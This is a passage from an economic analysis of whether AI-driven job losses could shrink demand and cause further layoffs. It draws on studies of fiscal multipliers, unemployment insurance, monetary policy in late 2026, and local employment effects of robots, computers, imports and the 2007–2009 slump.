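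Onaran and Galanis estimated each effect separately for the G20 countries. They classed the euro area, the United States, Britain, Japan, Turkey and South Korea as wage-led, and Canada, Australia, Argentina, Mexico, China, India and South Africa as profit-led. A later summary by the Greenwich Political Economy Research Centre (2015) describes consumption and investment together as wage-led, so a lower wage share can raise demand mainly through exports. If AI lowered the wage share in many countries at once, they couldn't all gain exports from one another.

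Critics question whether such estimates separate cause from effect. In a recession, firms often keep workers they don't need, so profits fall faster than wages and the wage share rises. Demand can then look profit-led in the data even if higher wages did nothing to cause the recession. Different methods also give different results for the same country. Nelson Barbosa-Filho and Lance Taylor (2006) modelled how output and the wage share move together over the business cycle and found that American demand was profit-led.

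Robert Blecker suggested in 2016 that both findings could be right, with demand more likely to be profit-led over a few years and wage-led over longer periods. The MPC ranges fit this pattern, since workers cut their spending further as their savings run out.

Peter Skott (2017) made the more basic objection that the effect of a change in the wage share depends on its cause. When employers gain bargaining power, wages can fall without firms having any new reason to invest. AI has come with a boom in data-centre investment, so estimates from earlier falls in the wage share may overstate the loss of demand while the boom lasts. If pay stays low after the boom ends, those estimates may become more accurate.

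## How far benefits, taxes and central banks shrink the multiplier in practice

The feedback ratios so far use a multiplier calculated from MPCs, taxes and imports. With the central MPCs, this multiplier is 1.22 in the first year after the job losses and 1.45 after several years. Economists have also measured multipliers directly, mostly by studying how output changes when governments spend more or less. Estimates from national data tend to be lower than these calculated values, and estimates from comparing regions tend to be higher. One reason is that central banks respond to national changes in spending but not to differences between regions.

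### National estimates

*Ten Years after the Financial Crisis* (Ramey 2019) surveyed the research on government spending and taxes since 2008. Most estimates of the multiplier for government purchases in rich countries lie between 0.6 and 1. An extra dollar of purchases therefore raises output by a dollar or less, so private spending stays the same or falls slightly. By comparison, the simplest textbook formula gives a multiplier of 2 even with an MPC of 0.5.

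Governments often spend more because the economy is weak, which can make their spending look less effective than it is. Researchers therefore look for changes in spending that have other causes. US studies often use military build-ups, because wars, not recessions, prompt them.

Estimates of the multiplier can depend heavily on how researchers calculate it. Ramey estimated a model with American data from 1939 to 2015. When she divided the later rise in output by the first jump in government spending, the multiplier reached 2.2. But spending kept rising for about a year after that jump, so some of the extra output came from the later spending. When she divided all the extra output by all the extra spending, the multiplier was between 0.7 and 1. A better method of converting percentages into dollars lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

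European estimates are similar. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (Chudziak, 2026) found multipliers mostly below 1 in the European Union's six largest economies.

Tax changes seem to have larger effects. Historical studies suggest that raising tax rates enough to collect an extra dollar reduces output by $2 to $3, although most of the models in Ramey's survey put the effect below $1. These estimates may be a poor guide to AI job losses, even though a tax rise, like a lost job, takes money from households. Chudziak notes that in a leading study by Christina and David Romer, taxes affected output mainly through investment rather than consumption. A fall in wages that raises profits is unlikely to discourage investment in the same way.

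### What regional comparisons leave out

*Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019) reviewed studies that compare regions of the same country and found an average multiplier of 1.8. At that multiplier, if the federal government gave Ohio $100 million more than Indiana for roads, Ohio's output would rise by $180 million relative to Indiana's.

If the Federal Reserve raises interest rates because of the road programme, it slows both states' economies, and the difference between them stays about the same. The comparison therefore leaves out the central bank's response. It also leaves out most of the cost, because taxpayers across the country pay for Ohio's roads.

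Chodorow-Reich argues that money from outside a region makes little difference to the regional multiplier when the spending is temporary. People who plan ahead spread a small windfall over many years, and people with no savings spend what they have, whoever pays the tax later. Regional estimates also miss some of the benefit because people buy many things from other states. He concludes that the national multiplier would be about 1.7 or more if the central bank did not respond.

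Ramey disputes this figure. Chodorow-Reich found that $100,000 of federal money from the 2009 American stimulus paid for about two jobs lasting a year, but gave North Dakota as much weight as California. When Ramey weighted the states by population, the estimate fell to 1.15 jobs, and then to 0.89 when she included the extra money that state and local governments had spent alongside the federal grants. That implies a multiplier of about 0.9 by Chodorow-Reich's own method of converting jobs into output. Ramey acknowledges that her version depends heavily on a few large states and has a weaker statistical basis.

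The next table shows the feedback ratio for several multipliers, keeping the central MPCs, a labour share of 60 per cent and a 25 per cent tax.

| Multiplier | Feedback ratio, first year | Feedback ratio, after several years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (low end of Ramey's range) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 (high end of Ramey's range) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1.22, rising to 1.45 (formula) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.7 (Chodorow-Reich, no central bank response) | 0.34 | 0.38 |

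AI would replace workers across the whole country, so the Fed would notice and could respond. The national estimates are therefore the better guide while the Fed is free to act, and a number closer to the regional estimates is better if it isn't. However, both kinds of study mostly cover temporary spending, and AI could reduce workers' pay permanently.

### When unemployment is high or rates are stuck

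The multiplier should be larger in a slump if firms can use idle workers and machines to produce more without raising prices. Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko reported in 2012 that the American multiplier was 2.2 in recessions and −0.3 in expansions. Valerie Ramey and Sarah Zubairy later found roughly the same multiplier whether unemployment was high or low.

Much of the difference comes from an assumption about how long recessions last. Winkler (2026), in *State-Dependent Local Projections and Vector Autoregressions*, explains that Auerbach and Gorodnichenko's method treats an economy in recession as if it will stay there for years. Ramey and Zubairy's method averages over what happened next, including recoveries. Winkler also shows that Auerbach and Gorodnichenko's method can produce an estimate outside the range of effects that could have occurred. The evidence that multipliers are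 higher in recessions is therefore rather weak.

There is better evidence that multipliers are larger when interest rates cannot fall or the central bank holds them down. Ramey reports estimates of about 1.5 for such periods in US history and 1.5 to 2.5 for Japan. Some models produce multipliers of 2 to 3 if rates stay fixed long enough.

Most of these studies average the effects of spending increases and cuts. Debortoli, Matthes and Barnichon (2021), in *Understanding the Size of the Government Spending Multiplier*, estimated them separately. The multiplier for cuts was above 1, and largest when unemployment was already high, while the multiplier for increases was well below 1 at all times. They argue that weaker demand leads to job losses because employers rarely cut wages and some households can't borrow, whereas part of any extra demand goes into higher pay.

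AI job losses would reduce demand, so the multiplier for cuts is the more relevant one. With that multiplier, the first-year feedback ratio would be 0.20 or higher, even if the central bank responds normally.

### What unemployment insurance does to the first round

Measured multipliers already include the effect of benefits that governments pay to people who lose their jobs in later rounds, but not the effect of benefits for the workers whom AI replaces directly. Benefits for those workers reduce the first-round change in demand.

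The average American unemployment benefit was $492 a week in the year to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Average pay in November was about $1,311 a week ($38.10 an hour for 34.4 hours), according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The benefit is about 38 per cent of that.

Suppose software replaces a claims handler who earns $1,311 a week, and the tax rate is 25 per cent. She loses $983 a week in take-home pay and, with an MPC of 0.55, cuts her spending by $541. The average benefit, taxed at the same rate, replaces $369 of that pay, so she cuts her spending by only $338. The owners who gain her wage spend an extra $98 in both cases. The benefit therefore reduces the first-round fall in demand by nearly half, from $442 a week to $239.

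Most unemployed Americans don't receive unemployment benefits, though. NELP (2026), a group that campaigns for workers' rights, counted 1.85 million people on state benefits in February 2026, about 24 per cent of the 7.57 million unemployed. Some of the others had quit their jobs, were looking for a first job, or had used up their benefits.

People dismissed from steady jobs are more likely to qualify for unemployment benefits, but many of them never claim. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) reports that, on average from 1996 to 2016, the share of the unemployed who were eligible ranged from 30.5 per cent in Alaska to 70.3 per cent in New Hampshire. Depending on the state, between 45 and 88 per cent of those eligible claimed. In a state near the middle of both ranges, about 40 per cent of the unemployed would have received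 benefits.

If benefits replace an average share *b* of displaced workers' pay, the first-round change in demand is

−((1 − b) × c_w − c_p) × (1 − t) × w

The table uses the central first-year MPCs, and applies the same benefits to people who lose their jobs in later rounds.

| Who receives benefits | Average share of lost pay replaced | Fall in first-round demand per $100 of lost pay | Feedback ratio |
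|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $33.75 | 0.25 |
| A quarter, at the average US rate | 9% | $29.90 | 0.21 |
| 40 per cent, at the average US rate | 15% | $27.60 | 0.19 |
| Everyone, at the average US rate | 38% | $18.20 | 0.12 |
| Everyone, at 60 per cent of pay | 60% | $9.00 | 0.06 |

American unemployment insurance now reduces the feedback by perhaps a fifth, and could halve it if everyone who lost a job received the average benefit. Benefits would have to replace 82 per cent of pay to remove the first-round loss completely.

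These reductions are probably somewhat too large, because the MPC of 0.55 already reflects part of the effect of benefits. It is based partly on an estimate by Patterson, who compared spending with lost earnings.

### Evidence on benefits and other stabilisers

Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani (2016), in *The Importance of Unemployment Insurance as an Automatic Stabilizer*, compared American counties with more and less generous unemployment benefits. When local employers cut jobs, employment and consumer spending fell by less in the generous counties. Raising generosity by one standard deviation, a typical gap between counties, reduced the effect of a bad shock on employment growth by a modest 7 per cent. They estimated that each dollar of benefits raised local output by about $1.90. This is a regional multiplier, so it leaves out the central bank's response.

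Rohan Kekre's *Unemployment Insurance in Macroeconomic Stabilization* (2023) uses a model of the national economy to study the benefit extensions of 2008 to 2014, when interest rates were close to zero. In the model, benefits raise demand because the unemployed have higher MPCs and because workers who expect support save less in case they lose their jobs. Kekre found a multiplier of about 1 or higher. He estimated that unemployment, which reached 10 per cent in those years, would have been up to 0.4 percentage points higher without the extensions.

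Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits, such as unemployment insurance, that cushion incomes in a downturn without any new decision. In *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle*, Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis (2016) modelled most of the American stabilisers together. They found that these had done little to smooth total output, although they mattered more when interest rates were stuck at zero. Programmes that gave money to people who had little, or insured them against losing their income, did more than taxes that only steadied average take-home pay.

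Kekre's results are compatible with McKay and Reis's. In normal times, benefits have less effect because the central bank is already steadying demand, and it may raise interest rates if benefits increase spending. Benefits matter most for total employment when the central bank cannot cut interest rates any further.

### More generous benefits in Germany

German unemployment insurance pays 60 per cent of previous take-home pay, or 67 per cent to parents. Most people with a steady work history can draw it for a year, and the oldest workers for two. Benefits are based on pay up to roughly €100,000 a year, so most office workers receive the full percentage.

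If everyone who lost a job to AI received benefits worth 60 per cent of their former pay, the feedback ratio would be 0.06, about a quarter of its level without benefits. The calculation keeps American marginal propensities to consume, taxes and imports to isolate the effect of benefits. The support would also last longer than in the United States, where most states stop paying after 26 weeks or sooner.

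Taxes and other benefits narrow the difference between Europe and the United States. In *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2012), Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl used detailed household data to simulate a rise in unemployment. In their simulation, taxes and benefits made up for 47 per cent of the lost income in the European Union and 34 per cent in the United States. Much of the American offset came from people paying less tax when they earn less, which the feedback formula already includes.

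### Why automation can bypass the stabilisers

Unemployment insurance works best for people who expect another job soon. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that Americans draw benefits for an average of 15.9 weeks and 36 per cent use up their entitlement. In November 2025, the average unemployed person had already been out of work for 23 weeks, according to YCharts' *US Average Duration of Unemployment* (2025). Someone whose occupation had lost most of its jobs to AI might need even longer to retrain or move.

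Suppose the claims handler is out of work for a year and then takes a job at 30 per cent less pay. Over three years she loses 1.6 years' worth of her old pay. Half a year of average benefits replaces only 12 per cent of that loss, because unemployment insurance pays nothing towards her lower wage in the second and third years. The benefits delay much of her cut in spending but do not prevent it. Unemployment insurance also pays nothing to workers who keep their jobs but accept lower pay because of AI.

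Graduates who can't find work usually don't get unemployment benefits either, because they haven't worked long enough to qualify. If firms mainly use AI to avoid hiring, unemployment can rise while the number of people on benefits hardly changes. Something similar happened in 2025, although NELP doesn't attribute it to AI. The number of unemployed Americans rose by almost 700,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, but about as many people received state benefits in February 2026 as a year earlier. In Florida, the unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent during 2025, while the number of people receiving benefits fell by 12.8 per cent.

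Benefit caps matter more for the white-collar workers whom AI is likely to replace. States typically pay about half of previous wages up to a weekly maximum. NELP reports that this maximum ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state. The average is $566, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026). The table shows how much of a worker's pay these rules replace.

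| Previous salary | Mississippi | State with the average cap | Washington state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 24% | 50% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 12% | 29% | 50% |
| $180,000 | 7% | 16% | 33% |

In a state with the average cap on unemployment benefits, the product manager in Citrini's scenario would receive 16 per cent of her $180,000 salary for at most half a year.

Automation also weakens the stabilising effect of taxes. In an ordinary recession, total income falls and households pay less tax, which offsets part of their lost income. When software replaces the claims handler, her income goes to owners, so total income does not fall at first. The government still loses revenue if it taxes profits less than wages.

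Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate the effective US tax rate at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on investment in equipment and software. The tax rate on profits as a whole is higher than 5 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, and wages are taxed at 25 per cent, the government loses $10 of revenue for each $100 that moves from wages to profits. Owners keep that $10 but, with an MPC of 0.10, spend only $1 of it.

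If the government borrows to cover the lost $10 of revenue, demand is slightly stronger than with equal tax rates. If it cuts its purchases instead, the first-round fall in demand grows from about $33 to $43. American state governments might have to make such cuts, because nearly all of them must balance their budgets. A tax system that depends on wages can therefore make the feedback worse, even though taxes normally reduce it.

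### How much room policy has in late 2026

The Fed could cut interest rates substantially, but in late 2026 it was raising them. On 9 December it raised its main rate by a quarter point, to a range of 4 to 4.25 per cent (Gioino 2026, *Fed unanimously hikes rates to 4%-4.25% and signals two more next year*). Its preferred measure of inflation was 3.8 per cent in October, well above its 2 per cent target, and the typical Fed official expected two more quarter-point increases in 2027. The Bank of England raised its rate to 4 per cent in November.

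The labour market gave the Fed little reason to cut interest rates. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, but Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people had stopped looking for work. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year.

In these conditions, the Fed could offset a small fall in demand from AI just by cancelling its planned interest rate increases. Lower demand would also reduce inflation, which the Fed wants. A moderate number of layoffs might therefore have a low multiplier in 2027, perhaps at the bottom of Ramey's range.

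A large shock would be harder to offset. The Fed cut its rate by about five points or more around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but it can now cut only about four before reaching zero. The automation case that Brault and colleagues modelled needed a cut of 3.34 points, which would use most of that. High inflation helps in one respect, because at today's inflation rate a zero interest rate would be almost −4 per cent in real terms. But the Fed would hesitate to cut if AI was pushing up prices.

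The federal government has less room to act than the Fed. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) put federal debt held by the public at about 100 per cent of GDP and the year's deficit at nearly 6 per cent. Gioino reports that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds was just under 5 per cent, which makes new borrowing expensive. Ramey also cites a study which found that, in countries with debts above 60 per cent of GDP, extra government spending did not raise output at first and later reduced it. That study pooled rich and developing countries, so its result may not apply to the United States.

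Better unemployment insurance would add little to this debt unless job losses were very large. If AI replaced 1 per cent of American workers, or about 1.6 million people, paying each the average benefit for a whole year would cost about $41 billion, little more than 0.1 per cent of GDP. By comparison, state programmes paid out $34.4 billion in unemployment benefits in 2025.

Offsetting a large fall in the labour share would cost much more. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* calculates the transfers needed to keep workers' total income at the level it would have reached after ten years without AI. If AI added almost nothing to growth and the labour share fell from 60 to 56.6 per cent, the government would have to transfer 2.7 per cent of GDP a year. If growth reached 10 per cent a year and the labour share fell to 22.9 per cent, the transfer would be 5.3 per cent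 of a far larger GDP. If growth reached 4.1 per cent and the share fell only to 51.4 per cent, workers would need no transfer.

The post suggests that the government could provide much of this help by replacing payroll taxes, which raise about 6 per cent of GDP, with a broad consumption tax. That would raise workers' take-home pay but wouldn't help people who had lost their jobs.

American unemployment benefits can be extended automatically in a severe downturn, but only after claims have risen a long way. Under the basic federal rule, a state adds up to 13 weeks of benefits when at least 5 per cent of its insured workers are drawing regular benefits and that share is well above its recent average. Some states also use a rule based on total unemployment. Nationally, the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits was 1.2 per cent in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). This share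 excludes people who have used up their regular benefits and graduates who have never had a job. A state could therefore have high unemployment caused by AI without reaching the threshold, and Congress would have to vote for any extra weeks.

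## What happened to other jobs when past automation, imports and slumps cut payrolls

Economists can look for the feedback directly by measuring how employment at other businesses changed after earlier shocks. Most of them compare places and separate tradable industries, such as car making and banking, which sell to customers far away, from non-tradable businesses, such as restaurants and hairdressers, which sell to people nearby. Non-tradable businesses should be the first to lose sales when local workers lose their pay.

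### Routine work in European regions

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, studied 238 regions in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010, when computers were taking over the routine work of office clerks and machine operators. For each extra percentage point in a region's initial share of routine jobs, tradable employment grew 0.12 to 0.24 per cent a year more slowly, and non-tradable employment 0.18 to 0.27 per cent a year faster. Total employment grew at about the same rate everywhere. Employment in local services therefore grew fastest where computers threatened the most work, the opposite of what the feedback predicts.

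Gregory and colleagues then built a model to separate the causes. As computers become cheaper, firms use them to replace routine workers. Costs and prices fall, customers buy more, and firms hire people for other tasks. The extra income supports jobs in local services. The table shows the effects on employment in millions of jobs, first if owners spend all their profits in the region that earns them, then if they spend none in Europe.

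| Effect, 1999–2010 | Profits spent locally | Profits leave Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace routine workers | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Cheaper products attract customers | +9.1 | +9.1 |
| People spend the extra income on local services | +16.6 | +9.2 |
| Net effect | +19.6 | +12.2 |

Owners' spending accounts for the whole difference of 7.4 million jobs between the two columns. The first column in effect gives owners an MPC of 1, and the second gives them an MPC of zero. The central estimates used earlier, 0.10 to 0.25, are much closer to the second. The net gain in that column is also less certain, with a range from a loss of 6 million jobs to a gain of 75 million.

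Both columns depend on how customers respond to lower prices. In the main estimate, a 1 per cent price cut raises a region's tradable sales by 1.5 per cent, so firms' revenue rises. In an alternative estimate with a weaker statistical basis, sales rise by only 0.52 per cent, so revenue falls. If the alternative is right and profits leave Europe, the paper's formulas imply that firms would want about 25 million fewer workers at unchanged wages, compared with 30 million more under the main estimate. Local services would account for 14 million of the loss. These original calculations give larger figures than the table because they leave out wage adjustment.

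The model also assumes that people spend all their income, so it can't produce a general shortage of demand. Its first column attributes 19.6 million jobs to routine-replacing technology when total employment in these countries grew by only 23 million, which leaves little for any other cause. The journal version, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2022), again finds net job growth and warns that this growth depends on who receives the gains.

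### Industrial robots in the United States

Robots had a very different effect on the places that adopted them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They used each area's mix of industries, and the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, to predict how many robots it would adopt. This kept purely American troubles, such as a badly run carmaker, from distorting the comparison.

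One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with other areas. Areas with many robots had not been doing worse before 1990, and the results for car making were similar to those for other industries.

Many of the lost jobs were in businesses that didn't need robots. In an estimate that separates industries, manufacturing accounts for 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in employment, and construction, shops and personal services account for most of the rest. So about 1.8 other jobs disappeared for each manufacturing job lost. This is some of the best evidence of feedback from automation, but 1.8 isn't quite a feedback ratio, because the manufacturing figure is net of any new factory jobs and some of the other lost jobs may have been at suppliers.

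Incomes help explain why local businesses suffered so much. Wage income fell steeply in the exposed areas, but income from profits and property didn't change noticeably, probably because the owners lived elsewhere. Their MPC at local shops was therefore close to zero. House prices and rents fell too. About three quarters of the extra people without jobs stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate rose by much less than employment fell.

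Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a smaller national loss, of 3.3 jobs per robot or 400,000 in total. Car buyers and shareholders all over the country benefit from lower prices and the profits, so some of the new jobs are outside the areas that lost the old ones. A comparison of areas leaves these jobs out. To include them, they used a model in which a robot does its tasks for 30 per cent less than people would. They urge more caution about the national figure than the local one.

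They also assume that each robot does the work of three people. A national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot is only slightly more, so in their model the gains and losses in other jobs nearly cancel out. But the model can't be used to test whether spending falls short, because its households spend everything they earn. In the model, employment falls because lower wages make people less willing to work.

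The same method showed no job losses from computers or from investment in equipment generally, which fits the European results. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, the number of jobs automation creates depends on how much money it saves, so a machine barely cheaper than the people it replaces creates few.

### Productivity and jobs in other industries

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured each industry's progress by the productivity growth of the same industry in other countries, to avoid confusing productivity with local booms and slumps.

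Productivity growth reduced employment in the industries where it happened by about 0.22 per cent of all jobs a year, but raised it by 0.35 per cent in the industries that bought their products. When telecoms and wholesale trade became more efficient, for example, the firms that relied on them hired more people. Suppliers added jobs equal to another 0.05 per cent, and higher total income added 0.30 per cent. The net gain was 0.48 per cent a year, or nearly a fifth over the whole period.

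The 0.30 is the least certain of these figures. Autor and Salomons found that employment in an industry grew by about 0.6 per cent when output in the rest of the economy grew by 1 per cent. They applied this relationship to the output that productivity growth added. But output and jobs also rise together when people spend more, so the calculation partly assumes that demand keeps up with productivity. Without this effect, the net gain is still about 0.18 per cent a year.

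Employment grew even though the same productivity growth lowered the labour share by a predicted 6 percentage points over 37 years. But the productivity measure covers every kind of improvement, including better management and new products, so the results may be too optimistic about the effects of technologies that mainly replace people.

### Service jobs in the slump of 2007–2009

In a slump caused by falling wealth, there is no new technology to lower prices or raise profits, so lost spending should be easier to see. American house prices collapsed after 2006, much more in some counties than in others. Mian and Sufi used this difference in *What explains high unemployment?* to measure how many people lost their jobs because households spent less.

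Mian and Sufi found that restaurants and shops cut the most jobs in the counties where homeowners had lost the most wealth, while factory job losses were similar across counties. Weak spending would produce this pattern, because restaurants and shops depend on local customers and factories sell to the whole country. Mian and Sufi estimated the effect of lost spending on non-tradable jobs, which are those that depend on local customers, and assumed that households had cut their purchases of tradable goods in proportion. They concluded that weaker demand caused almost 4 million job losses, or 65 per cent of the total.

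The published version, *What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?*, rules out several other causes, including exposure to the construction industry and a local shortage of credit. It also finds little sign that labour markets adjusted. Tradable industries in the worst-hit counties didn't expand significantly, so a waiter who lost his job could not count on a local exporter to hire him.

Economists still disagree about how much of the slump began with households. *How does household credit affect employment?* (Mondragon, 2015) contrasts Mian and Sufi's account with that of Chodorow-Reich and others, who argue that troubled banks lent less to firms, which then cut investment and jobs. Giroud and Mueller (2017) object that Mian and Sufi's explanation leaves out firms. Their paper, *Firm Leverage, Consumer Demand, and Unemployment during the Great Recession*, finds that when local spending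 fell, businesses belonging to heavily indebted firms cut more jobs than others did. The feedback from AI layoffs could therefore depend on the debts of restaurants and shops as well as those of the people laid off.

The slump is strong evidence that lost household spending destroys jobs at other businesses. But it doesn't provide a feedback ratio for automation, because it began with a loss of wealth from which hardly anyone gained, and because the Federal Reserve couldn't cut its interest rate any further for most of the period after 2008.

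### Local job multipliers

A local job multiplier measures how many other jobs in the same area depend on one job. In *Local Multipliers* (2010), Enrico Moretti compared the growth of American cities and found that each extra manufacturing job led to 1.6 jobs in local non-tradable businesses. The figure was 2.5 for a skilled tradable job and 1 for an unskilled one, because skilled workers earn more and so spend more on local services.

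Later estimates are often lower. Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland (2019) concluded that one new job in an industry that sells outside the area typically leads to between 0.3 and 0.7 others.

*The China Syndrome*, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013), examines job losses from Chinese import competition, rather than job gains, in the same 722 commuting zones that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. Over a decade, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 0.60 percentage points. The share in other jobs fell by 0.18 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, but pay in those jobs fell by about 0.8 per cent. Local service employers seem to have responded more by lowering pay than by laying people off, perhaps because former factory workers were competing for the same jobs.

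Daron Acemoglu and co-authors (2016) later estimated that Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Only about 560,000 were manufacturing jobs lost directly to import competition. Most of the others were at firms that supplied the factories, so the total is weak evidence about household spending. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2019) found that areas with many graduates replaced most of their lost factory jobs with service jobs, while less educated areas didn't.

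| Study | First change | Other local jobs gained or lost for each job |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti | US manufacturing job gained | 1.6 gained |
| Bartik and Sotherland | US job gained in an industry selling outside the area | 0.3 to 0.7 gained |
| Gregory and colleagues | European tradable job gained through cheaper products | 1.0 to 1.8 gained |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US manufacturing job lost where robots spread | 1.8 lost |
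| Autor, Dorn and Hanson | US manufacturing job lost to Chinese imports | 0.3 lost, not distinguishable from zero |

Most of these figures are well above the formula's central feedback ratios of 0.25 to 0.37. But they don't contradict the formula, because a local figure can be higher or lower than the national one.

### Why local figures don't apply to a whole country

Suppose software replaces a worker in a small town who earned $1,000 a week. With the central long-run MPCs and a 25 per cent tax, she cuts her spending by about $560, half of it at local businesses. The town loses $280 of sales, and producers elsewhere lose another $280. The owners, who live all over the country, spend about $190 more. National first-round demand therefore falls by about $375. An economist who compares this town with others will find only the town's own $280 loss, because the other gains and losses are spread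 across all towns.

In this case, the local figure is too low. If the worker had done four fifths of her spending in town, the local loss would have been $450, which is more than the national loss.

A new factory also attracts workers from other cities, and their spending creates jobs for local hairdressers. The cities they left lose that spending, so the country gains much less than the city with the factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that people moved away from places with many robots, although their estimates are imprecise. This migration accounted for about a quarter of the fall in employment there.

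Production can move as well. If high costs drive a furniture maker in one state out of business, a competitor in another may hire more people to serve the failed firm's customers. Local comparisons, like regional fiscal multipliers, leave out the central bank's response.

Local figures are therefore better evidence that the feedback exists than of its national size. They are most useful for predicting which businesses would lose customers and where.

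### Whether productivity gains reduce employment at first

National data avoid these problems, but they make it harder to separate the effect of technology from other influences. Firms need fewer workers when productivity grows faster than sales, which could happen for a time after any improvement, even if sales eventually catch up.

Jordi Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, found that hours of work fell after technological improvements in the United States between 1948 and 1994, and in most of the other large rich economies he studied. To identify these improvements, he assumed that only technology can change output per hour permanently. He argued that hours fell because prices adjust slowly, so demand doesn't immediately rise as much as firms' capacity to produce.

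Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball (2006) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*. Measured productivity rises in a boom partly because people work harder and machines are used more, so they removed this effect from industry data. They found that when technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply while output changed little. Hours returned to normal after several years, and output then rose strongly.

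Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson objected that Galí's result depended on using changes in hours worked. When they used the level of hours instead, hours rose after technology improved. Fernald replied in 2007 that slow shifts in productivity growth had distorted their results, and that once he allowed for these shifts, hours fell whether he used levels or changes.

The effect also varies over time. Autor and Salomons cite work by Michelle Alexopoulos and Jon Cohen (2016), who found that new technology lowered American unemployment between 1909 and 1949. Galí, David López-Salido and Javier Vallés (2003) found that the post-war fall in hours largely disappeared after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979. They credit the Fed for letting demand grow with what the economy could produce.

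This research supports the view that policy determines the outcome, at least for ordinary improvements in technology. Automation could be harder to offset, because it also moves income from workers to owners.

### How recessions speed up automation

A spiral would also require falling sales to cause more automation. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all American losses in routine occupations since the 1980s happened during downturns, roughly when sales were falling. Employers didn't restore those jobs afterwards, which helps explain why total employment recovered so slowly after the last few recessions.

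Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied job advertisements in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). In the cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit hardest, employers began to ask for more education, experience and computer skills, and they were still doing so in 2015, long after workers had stopped being easy to find. The same employers invested more in computers, which suggests that they had changed how they worked and weren't just being choosier.

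A firm has reason to automate in a slump because it loses less output while it reorganises, it may already be dismissing people, and its managers are under pressure to cut costs. But a slump makes it harder to pay for new machines. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) compared recoveries in 17 countries and found no evidence that modern technology had caused jobless recoveries outside the United States.

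*What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (Rosalsky, 2026) applies this research to a possible crash in AI investment. Workers could lose their jobs in the resulting recession, and AI could take over their work before employers start hiring again.

The feedback formula can include this effect. Suppose each directly automated job costs *f* further jobs, and each of those leads employers to automate *g* jobs that they would otherwise have kept. The total number of jobs lost for each job automated at the start is

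(1 + f) / (1 − f × g)

If *f* is 0.33, the central long-run ratio, and *g* is zero, the total is 1.33. The total rises to 1.42 if *g* is 0.2 and to 1.59 if *g* is 0.5. The losses would continue without limit only if each job lost to weak demand caused firms to automate at least three more. Nobody has measured *g*. Jaimovich and Siu's findings don't provide it, because many of the routine jobs that disappeared in recessions would have disappeared a few years later anyway.

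### What is different about AI

AI is more like the computers in the European study than like industrial robots, because it can do office work in almost every industry and may save a lot of money. But the European gains came from customers buying more when prices fell, and there is little sign so far that firms are passing on their savings from AI.

AI could also spread much faster than past automation did. The share of European workers in routine jobs fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The United States added one robot per thousand workers over 14 years. Autor and Salomons attribute an average fall in the labour share of about 0.16 points a year to productivity, whereas the labour share falls by 2.5 points a year in Citrini's scenario.

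The speed of job losses matters because people cut their spending soon after they lose their pay, while new jobs take time to appear. Suppose each lost job is replaced five years later. If technology removes 0.22 per cent of jobs a year, as in Autor and Salomons's estimates, the economy is short of about 1.1 per cent of its jobs at any time. If it removes 2 per cent a year, the shortage reaches 10 per cent. Results from decades of gradual change therefore can't rule out a severe slump during a fast transition, even if the long-run outcome is the same.

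Robots lowered wages mainly in the bottom third of the pay scale, while the workers most exposed to AI tend to earn more than average. Moretti's figures suggest that a city could lose more than twice as many service jobs after losing a well-paid job as after losing a low-paid one. Laid-off professionals could delay those losses by spending their savings.

Job losses from AI may also be less concentrated. A family in a town that had lost its factory could look for work in a growing city. If AI replaces office staff in most large cities at once, moving will help less. But more of the people who gain from AI live in those cities, so local restaurants may keep customers that the factory towns lost altogether.

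## What the feedback adds to forecasts of unemployment from AI

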